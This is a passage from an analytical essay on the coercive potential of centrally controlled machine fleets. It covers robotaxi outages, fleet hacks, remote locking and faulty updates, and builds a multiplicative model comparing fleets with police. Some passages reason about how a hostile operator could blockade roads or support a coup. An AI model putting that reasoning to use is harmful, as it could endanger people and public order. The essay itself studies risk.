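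The correction did not last. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles declared Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides throughout the country. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

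The two freeway pauses suggest that an operator can keep its cars off a type of road much more easily than it can make them behave correctly there. Blocking a road with stationary cars would be simple, but a plan that required hundreds of cars to respond sensibly to police lines, barriers and crowds would be far more likely to go wrong.

Floods led to two further pauses that month. Waymo reduced the number of cars on the road as a storm approached the Bay Area, then halted service there at around 11 a.m. on 18 November. At least two cars were stranded in San Francisco, one of them blocking a flooded junction, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that stuck robotaxis caused traffic jams. Service was still suspended at 3 p.m.

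Before the next storm, Waymo suspended all Bay Area rides from 4 a.m. on 23 November, after city officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). With a day's notice, Waymo could clear about 1,200 cars from the streets with little visible trouble, whereas during the unexpected power cut it had taken an evening and a call from the mayor.

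San Francisco had to rely on requests because California regulates robotaxis at state level. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Lurie contacted the state about what could be done when Waymos worsened the traffic around the 4 July celebrations. The state's new rules give local emergency officials more power. Companies must leave a marked area when told to and answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. San Francisco could not get through for 53 minutes during a blackout, and it would have had even less influence over a company that did not want to answer.

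### Taxis sent to one street

On 1 September 2022 hackers sent dozens of taxis to the same address on Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road into central Moscow. The taxis belonged to the ride-hailing service of the Russian technology company Yandex and had human drivers. Yandex said the resulting traffic jam delayed drivers by about 40 minutes before its security staff stopped the false orders. Hackers using the name Anonymous claimed responsibility and said the attack was a protest against the invasion of Ukraine, but they gained no concession.

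A few dozen cars are a tiny share of Moscow's taxis, so the hackers relied on concentrating them in one place rather than on fleet size. The drivers offered little protection at first because each received what looked like an ordinary job and could not see that colleagues had the same one. Once they understood, they could leave, whereas a driverless car would wait for a new instruction.

People can send many autonomous cars to one place without hacking them. In 2025 Riley Walz, a programmer in San Francisco, persuaded about 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street as a prank. Waymo then refused rides in the surrounding blocks until the next morning. An operator can quickly disperse its own cars if it wants to, which is another reason accidents and pranks end sooner than a deliberate blockade might.

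### Thousands of vacuum cleaners

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was trying to steer his robot vacuum cleaner with a video game controller when he gained access to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and see floor plans of their owners' homes. He reported the flaw without exploiting it, and the manufacturer, DJI, said automatic updates had fixed the flaw.

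This fleet of vacuum cleaners was larger and far more widely spread than all the robotaxis in the United States, and for a time one person outside the company had access to it. Its coercive potential was still close to zero, since a vacuum cleaner cannot block a street or hold anybody in a room. The recordings could have been used for blackmail, but that falls outside the physical coercion considered here.

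The case is worrying mainly because it shows that a single mistake could give a stranger access to thousands of household robots. A similar mistake in heavier machines would be much more serious. The case does not show that any robotaxi fleet has such a flaw, and robotaxi companies have more to lose and fewer machines to protect.

### Tractors and buses that their makers can stop

In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some ended up in Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, where the thieves could not start them because the machines had been locked remotely, CNN reported that May. Tracking equipment in the machines let the dealer follow their journey.

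Remote locking worked well at denying the thieves use of the machines, but there is no report that it made them return anything. CNN's contact said the thieves were looking for people who could bypass the lock, and that the machines would be valuable even as spare parts. A lock gives its holder leverage only over someone who needs the machine to work and has no other way to restart it.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested a Chinese-made Yutong electric bus and an older Dutch one inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. It found that Yutong could access its bus's battery and power controls over a mobile network to install updates and diagnose faults. In theory, the maker could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable, though the test did not show that it had ever done so. Yutong could not steer the bus remotely, and the Dutch bus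 could not receive over-the-air updates.

Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused this access. Ruter said that technicians could easily disconnect a bus, because all its outside connections passed through one point, and that it was working on ways to inspect updates before they arrived. Stopping buses would at first strand passengers and block some roads. After that, the main effect would be a shortage of transport until mechanics had disconnected and restarted each vehicle.

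### Two updates that reached millions of machines

Tesla's December 2023 recall reached over two million cars in the United States, far more than any robotaxi incident has affected. The software update added more prominent warnings and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It caused no known disruption on the roads.

Tesla could send software to two million cars, but the remedy was less effective than one might expect from that number. Drivers still controlled many details of how the cars behaved. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating whether the remedy was adequate after identifying 20 crashes in cars that had received it. The agency noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it.

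A faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike did far more damage. On 19 July 2024 it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and hospitals postponed operations. The computers depended on a single update channel, as many cars do.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix the others, many of which would not start until someone repaired them by hand. The company said 97 per cent of its affected Windows software was running again by 25 July. Fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows machines had crashed, but many of them were used at check-in desks and in hospital wards. As in San Francisco and Wuhan, the damage depended more on where the machines were than on their share of the total.

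### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Machines | Spread | Kind of control | Physical effect | Time to recovery | Compliance gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut, Dec 2025 | 829 Waymo cars, 1,593 stops | Up to a third of one city | Accidental stop, then recall to depots | Blocked junctions, delayed an ambulance and fire crews | Most service back next day | None by Waymo; the mayor asked it to clear the streets |
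| Wuhan stoppage, Mar 2026 | About 100 Apollo Go cars | Main roads of one city | Accidental stop | Congestion, collisions, stranded passengers | Up to 2 hours for passengers, 4 months for service | None |
| Waymo weather pause, May 2026 | Fleets in four cities | Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas | Deliberate withdrawal | Loss of rides | No clear date | None |
| Waymo freeway pauses, May and Nov 2026 | Cars on freeways | Four regions, then five | Deliberate limit on roads used | Loss of freeway rides | About 2 months, then still in force in late Nov | None by Waymo; California imposed limits |
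| Bay Area flood pauses, Nov 2026 | About 1,200 Waymo cars | One region | Deliberate withdrawal | Loss of rides, at least two stranded cars | Over 4 hours on 18 Nov; no end date given on 23 Nov | None |
| Yandex hack, Sept 2022 | Dozens of taxis with drivers | One street in Moscow | False dispatch orders | Traffic jam | About 40 minutes | None |
| DJI vacuum access, Feb 2026 | Nearly 7,000 | Homes in 24 countries | Mainly observation | None | Fixed by automatic updates | None |
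| Stolen Ukrainian tractors, 2022 | 27 farm machines | One dealer, then Chechnya | Remote locking | Machines would not start | No known recovery | None known |
| Norwegian bus tests, 2025 | 2 buses | One test site | Possible stop through update access | None | Not applicable | None |
| Tesla recall, Dec 2023 | Over 2 million cars | United States | Software update | Changed warnings and limits on automatic steering | Not applicable | The regulator obtained a recall |
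| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | Worldwide | Accidental stop through an update | Cancelled flights and hospital disruption | Hours to over a week | None |

The number of machines is a poor predictor of their physical effect. About 100 robotaxis in Wuhan caused more disruption than two million updated Teslas, and dozens of taxis on one street were more disruptive than 7,000 vacuum cleaners in homes. The cases are too few and too different for a statistical test, but they fit the view that fleet size only multiplies the effect of a fleet's other attributes.

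### From disruption to obedience

Nobody made a demand in any of the robotaxi incidents, so the incidents cannot show whether a city would give in to one.

A deliberate blockade could do more harm than the accidental stoppages did. Those cars stalled more or less by chance, and their operators wanted to clear them. A hostile operator could stop its cars on a bridge at rush hour, refuse to answer the phone and leave them there. But judging a blockade by the accidents could also exaggerate the danger, because police treated the stoppages as traffic problems. If a company announced that it was blocking ambulances on purpose, police would not wait on hold for 53 minutes. They could smash windows, tow the cars without regard for damage and arrest the people in charge.

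Stopping machines has in some cases led people to comply with a demand. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline after five days. It knew how much the criminals wanted, could pay that amount, and had reason to believe that paying would speed its recovery. The same conditions held when American car lenders disabled the cars of people who had missed payments.

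In December 2023 the security research group Dragon Sector reported that trains made by the Polish company Newag contained code that stopped them from running after they had spent time in competitors' workshops. Newag denied installing it. If the researchers are right, the code was presumably meant to force railways to bring their trains back to Newag for repairs. At least one railway avoided this because the researchers got its trains running again.

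The closest a robotaxi operator has come to making people comply involved a single car. In July 2026 NPR reported that Waymo had disabled a car with two 15-year-olds aboard who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it, and had alerted the police (Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*). Waymo relied on the police to deal with the passengers, so its action would be hard to repeat against passengers whom the police had no reason to question.

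Companies can also put pressure on a government by withdrawing a service. Uber and Lyft left Austin in May 2016 after voters kept a local rule requiring fingerprint checks on drivers. They returned a year later, when Texas passed a law that overrode the city. The companies had lobbied for the law, so their departure was only part of the reason they won. The episode suggests that a robotaxi company with many dependent passengers might gain more by withdrawing its cars than by blocking streets with them.

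In the robotaxi cases, it was mostly companies that complied with governments. Waymo parked its cars after the mayor's call and left California's freeways when the state ordered it to, and Chinese officials stopped an industry from expanding. These companies wanted to keep their permits, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an operator that had already decided to break the law would act.

The public record may also omit threats that succeeded. A failed threat would probably become known, since the victim would have good reason to report it. But a threat that worked in a private meeting might never lead to a stoppage, and neither side would be keen to talk about it. The lack of known cases is therefore reasonable evidence that operators do not openly coerce governments with their fleets, but weaker evidence that no official has ever taken the possibility into account.

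## The three measures applied to the same fleets

The earlier multiplication of fleet size by other factors needs one addition, the share of machines that are available at a given moment. The number of usable machines is then

*U* = *N* × *p* × *a* × *c*

and the fleet's total effect in a given task is

*E* = *U* × *e*

Here *N* is fleet size, and *p* is the share of units that are in the relevant place or can reach it in time, which reflects geographic spread. *a* is the share that are available, meaning charged, working and connected for machines, or on duty for police officers. *c* is the share that would carry out one party's command, which reflects central software control in a fleet of machines and obedience in a police force. *e* is the effect per unit. Each share applies only to the units left after the previous step, so a broken car in the wrong city is excluded only once.

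The factors multiply because a machine has to meet every condition at once, so a factor close to zero has almost the same effect as zero. If only one in 100,000 machines can reach the place, a fleet of a million has at most ten usable machines. Moderate shortfalls also compound. If each of the three shares is a half, only an eighth of the fleet is usable.

### Four fleets in San Francisco

Suppose one party wants as many units as possible on the streets of San Francisco within an hour, on an ordinary day and without preparation.

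| Fleet | Fleet size | Share in place | Share available | Share obeying | Usable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars, Bay Area | 1,200 | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.6 | 0.95 (assumed) | 340 |
| Amazon warehouse robots, worldwide | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.8 (assumed) | 0.95 (assumed) | 0 |
| Teslas in the US recall, as cameras | 2,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.9 (assumed) | 0.5 (assumed) | 2,250 |
| Teslas in the US recall, stopped in traffic | 2,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.5 (assumed) | 125 |
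| San Francisco police | 1,535 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.9 (assumed) | 180 |

The share in place is the least certain value for Waymo. If its cars were spread evenly over the service area, only 14 per cent would be in the city. But they cluster where people want rides, and Waymo had roughly 1,000 cars in San Francisco in December 2025. Its Bay Area zone has grown since September, according to Lambert, and this may have drawn some cars out of the city.

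In *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, Herger (2026) counted about 200 Waymos at one depot at around 2:30 p.m., which gives a rough check on availability. Those cars were a sixth of the regional fleet, so at most five sixths could have been on the road. Other depots and charging sites probably held cars too, so the count is compatible with an estimate of 60 per cent availability.

At the national rate of ownership, San Francisco would have about 5,000 of the recalled Teslas. The table assumes that half their owners have installed an update that sends camera images to the company or stops the car at a set time. Only the 5 per cent moving at that time would obstruct traffic by stopping.

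The San Francisco Police Department (2025) assigned 1,031 of its 1,565 sworn officers to patrol, which gives the patrol share of 0.66. Its written analysis dates the staffing figures to June 2023, but its slides on the same analysis (San Francisco Police Department, 2025) date them to June 2025. The total number of officers has changed over the years, but the share on patrol has probably changed less.

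### The ranking in four tasks

The effect per unit depends on the task, and nobody has measured it for these machines. The values below are assumptions, scaled so that a patrol officer's effect is 1.

A robotaxi also gets 1 for watching people, because it has cameras on all sides but cannot follow anyone indoors. A Tesla gets 0.25, since many are parked in garages or facing walls. Surveillance alone is not coercion as defined here, but the other tasks depend on it.

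For blocking movement, a robotaxi gets 1 and a Tesla 0.3, because the operator can choose where the robotaxi stops, while the Tesla stops wherever it happens to be. For detaining people, a robotaxi gets 0.02 and a Tesla 0.01, because either could at most delay the people already inside, who can usually open a door.

The table multiplies these values by the usable units. The quantity in brackets is the one whose plausible improvement would raise the result most.

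| Task | Waymo cars | Amazon robots | Teslas | City police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching people | 340 (fleet size) | 0 (geographic spread) | 560 (effect per unit) | 180 (availability) |
| Blocking movement | 340 (fleet size) | 0 (geographic spread) | 40 (central software control) | 180 (availability) |
| Detaining people | 7 (effect per unit) | 0 (geographic spread) | 1 (effect per unit) | 180 (availability) |
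| Displacing a government | Near 0 (effect per unit) | 0 (geographic spread) | Near 0 (effect per unit) | No reliable value (obedience) |

The Teslas rank first at watching people, the robotaxis at blocking movement and the police at detaining people. Amazon's robots are the second largest fleet but rank last in every task. They would rank first if the comparison were made inside a warehouse, where about 2,300 of the 3,000 robots in an average building could act at once.

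The police lead in detention is the most secure result. To match it, a robotaxi would have to be more than half as effective as an officer at detaining people, and it is far less effective than that because it has no hands. The Teslas' lead in surveillance is much less secure, because it disappears if a parked Tesla captures less than about 15 per cent of what a robotaxi captures.

A single number is a poor measure of the ability to displace a government. A few dozen city police officers could enter city hall, but far fewer would obey an order to do so than an ordinary order. If one in ten obeyed, about 20 of those on patrol would take part. They would then need other officers, officials and courts to accept the result. The cars' effect per unit is close to zero unless they support people who could form a new government.

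### How the ranking changes

The order for blocking movement depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Waymo cars | Teslas | Police | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 40 | 180 | Waymo |
| Waymo's cars are spread evenly over its service area | 100 | 40 | 180 | Police |
| Both Waymo and the police have a day to prepare | 510 | 40 | 460 | Waymo |
| The same, and half the patrol officers in three counties are in the city | 510 | 40 | 1,000 | Police |
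| Waymo has 6,300 cars in the region | 1,800 | 40 | 180 | Waymo |
| An update lets Teslas drive to a chosen place with nobody inside | 340 | 2,250 | 180 | Tesla |

Waymo loses its lead over the city police if fewer than about 27 per cent of its cars can reach the city within the hour. The police also come first if they have time to bring in officers from neighbouring towns.

The last change has by far the largest effect. It raises the Teslas' result about 60-fold without adding a car, because parked cars become available and each can go where it would obstruct the most traffic. Waymo's result rises only about fivefold if the company reaches 20,000 cars and keeps the same share in the Bay Area. A new self-driving permit for customers' cars could therefore increase the potential for blocked streets more than several years of robotaxi growth.

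These results measure how much each fleet could obstruct, not who would win a confrontation, since the police can also arrest the operator's staff.

### Similar formulas for weapons and countries

Military engineers have used similar expressions since at least the 1960s. The US Air Force set up the Weapon System Effectiveness Industry Advisory Committee (WSEIAC) in 1963 to find a common way of predicting whether a weapon would work. WSEIAC's *Final Summary Report* (1965) makes effectiveness depend on whether the system is ready when the mission begins, whether it keeps working during the mission, and what it achieves if it does. The committee found one set of official requirements whose separate probabilities and performance limits, when combined, allowed a system that worked less than 4 times in 100. Someone checking each requirement separately could easily have missed this.

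In *A Framework for a Defense Systems Effectiveness Modeling and Analysis Capability*, Green and Stracener multiply the probabilities of readiness, reliability, survivability and capability. The expression for fleets has no survivability factor, so it describes only the start of a blockade. At the rate of 100 cars an hour assumed earlier, tow trucks would clear Waymo's 340 cars in about three and a half hours.

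According to the Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities* (2019), the military analyst Trevor Dupuy calculated combat power by multiplying a force's strength by two factors, one for the circumstances of the battle and one for the human qualities of its troops. He held that the side with more combat power always wins. This claim is hard to test because an analyst can adjust those two factors until the formula fits a known result. But Dupuy's work on casualties separately supports including circumstances. The Dupuy Institute reports that he found no direct relationship between raw force ratios and casualty rates, although ratios adjusted for circumstances did affect them.

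Indices of national power differ more in whether they multiply their components. Höhn's *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power* (2011) collected 69 formulas and found that 73 per cent used arbitrary weights. The most widely used index, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a country's share of the world total on six measures, including military personnel, energy consumption and population. A later variant multiplies the six shares and takes the sixth root, so a country that is very weak on one measure scores much lower.

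Averaging would rank some fleets wrongly. If each fleet's size were expressed as a share of the two million Teslas and averaged with its three other shares, Amazon's robots would score 0.56 and Waymo's cars 0.51. The robots would rank higher at blocking a street, even though they are indoors and cannot reach it. An average suits resources that can replace one another, but a fleet's obedience cannot make up for its lack of access to the street.

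Some evidence also suggests that people judge power by multiplying its components rather than adding them. Höhn describes a 1969 survey by the political scientist Allen Shinn, who asked students to rate the power of imaginary countries. An additive model explained 79 per cent of the variation in the average ratings of 25 students, and a multiplicative model explained 98 per cent. In Shinn's final formula, doubling a country's population raised its perceived power by only about a third. The survey was very small and measured only impressions of power, but those impressions matter when somebody is deciding whether to give in to a threat.

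Michael Beckley (2018) argues in *The power of nations* that gross measures of resources exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries, which spend much of what they have on policing, protecting and serving their own people. He finds that net measures, which deduct what a country needs for these purposes, better predict the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics*, his formula builds on an earlier idea of combining total output with output per person.

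The same deduction would weaken the police more than a fleet operator. If half of the 180 officers had to keep answering emergency calls, only 90 could deal with a blockade. A company willing to break the law could cancel its passengers' bookings and use every available car.

Nicholas Kitchen (2026) rejects single scores for national power in *Methods of National Power Analysis*. He argues that most resources are useful only for particular purposes and that no common unit exists for adding them up. He recommends assessing each area of competition separately and using simulations to find out how people would respond. His argument supports a separate ranking for each task rather than adding the four results into one score for coercive potential. He also warns that rankings can give false confidence, which is a fair criticism of any table with this many assumed values.

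None of these formulas was designed for private fleets. They support multiplying together conditions that must all hold at once, but they give no values for what a robotaxi can do to a crowd.

### Three thought experiments

A fleet of a million household robots with a million independent owners would be enormous, but each owner could command only one robot. The share that obeys any one person would be one in a million, and the largest force under one command would be a single robot.

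If 5,000 robots obey whoever holds one digital key, and the two fleets are equally well placed and equally available, the keyholder has 5,000 times as many usable machines as any one owner in the million-robot fleet. To match the keyholder, an organiser would have to persuade one in 200 of the million owners. Spreading ownership among many people provides safety only if control of the software is spread too, because if the maker of the million robots could change their software and 90 per cent accepted the change, the maker would command 900,000 robots, or 180 times as many as the keyholder.

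A single key is also a weakness, because the usable fleet falls from 5,000 to zero at once if the authorities seize or cancel it. Independent owners who have agreed on a goal are harder to stop. In early 2022, truck drivers protesting against Canada's pandemic rules blocked central Ottawa with hundreds of vehicles for about three weeks. Each driver controlled one truck, and their shared purpose coordinated them as central software would coordinate a robotaxi fleet. Many towing companies refused to help the police remove the trucks, and the federal government invoked emergency powers before the police cleared the streets.

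In the third case, a small team of engineers has an even chance of refusing to send an order to Waymo's 340 usable cars. The operator would have either all 340 cars or none, so multiplying by a half gives an average of 170 that would never occur. If a blockade needed 250 cars, the operator would have enough half the time, even though the average is below 250.

A police force with the same average obedience behaves differently. If each of about 200 patrol officers on duty independently had an even chance of obeying, the number who obeyed would nearly always be between 85 and 115, so the force would almost never fail completely or act at full strength. For a fleet under central control, it is therefore better to report the full number of machines and the chance that the order goes out separately than to multiply them.

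### Where multiplication fails

The chance that stopped cars will block a road does not rise in proportion to their number. Vivek and colleagues give a formula for roads with any number of lanes. For one kilometre of a three-lane road, the formula gives a chance of a complete block of about 2 per cent with 3 randomly placed stopped cars per lane, 15 per cent with 6 and 74 per cent with 12. Doubling the number per lane from 3 to 6 therefore makes a block more than seven times as likely, while doubling it from 12 to 24 can raise the chance by only about a third.

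The threshold is not perfectly sharp. Vivek and colleagues found that disruptive jams generally begin at about 5 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, well below the 13 that break up Manhattan's street network. Ordinary traffic accidents offer little help in checking these numbers, because New York has recorded at most about 30 at the same time, too few to come near the threshold.

An operator that can direct its cars does not depend on chance. Three cars side by side close a three-lane road, so each of the first three has a large effect and any more add almost nothing. The first cars to arrive can also create a jam that delays the rest. The share of cars in place then depends on how many the operator has already sent, although it is fixed in the expression.

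A bluff can produce compliance even when the expression equals zero. WSEIAC describes a country that threatens missile retaliation but has only a well-hidden squadron of wooden missiles. The threat might deter an enemy, although the missiles would be useless in a war. The committee left such psychological effects to military judgement because it could not quantify them. Similarly, somebody could claim to have hijacked two million cars, and a mayor might have to decide how to respond before the carmaker could check the claim.

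Coordination among people causes the largest errors when the task is displacing a government. In the earlier example, officers join a coup once they think its chance of success is above 75 per cent. If they put the chance at 72 per cent and the fleet raised it to 77 by blocking roads around the capital, all of them would join. If they started at 40 per cent, the same blockade would raise it to 45 and none of them would. The fleet, its location and the operator's control over it would be the same in both cases.
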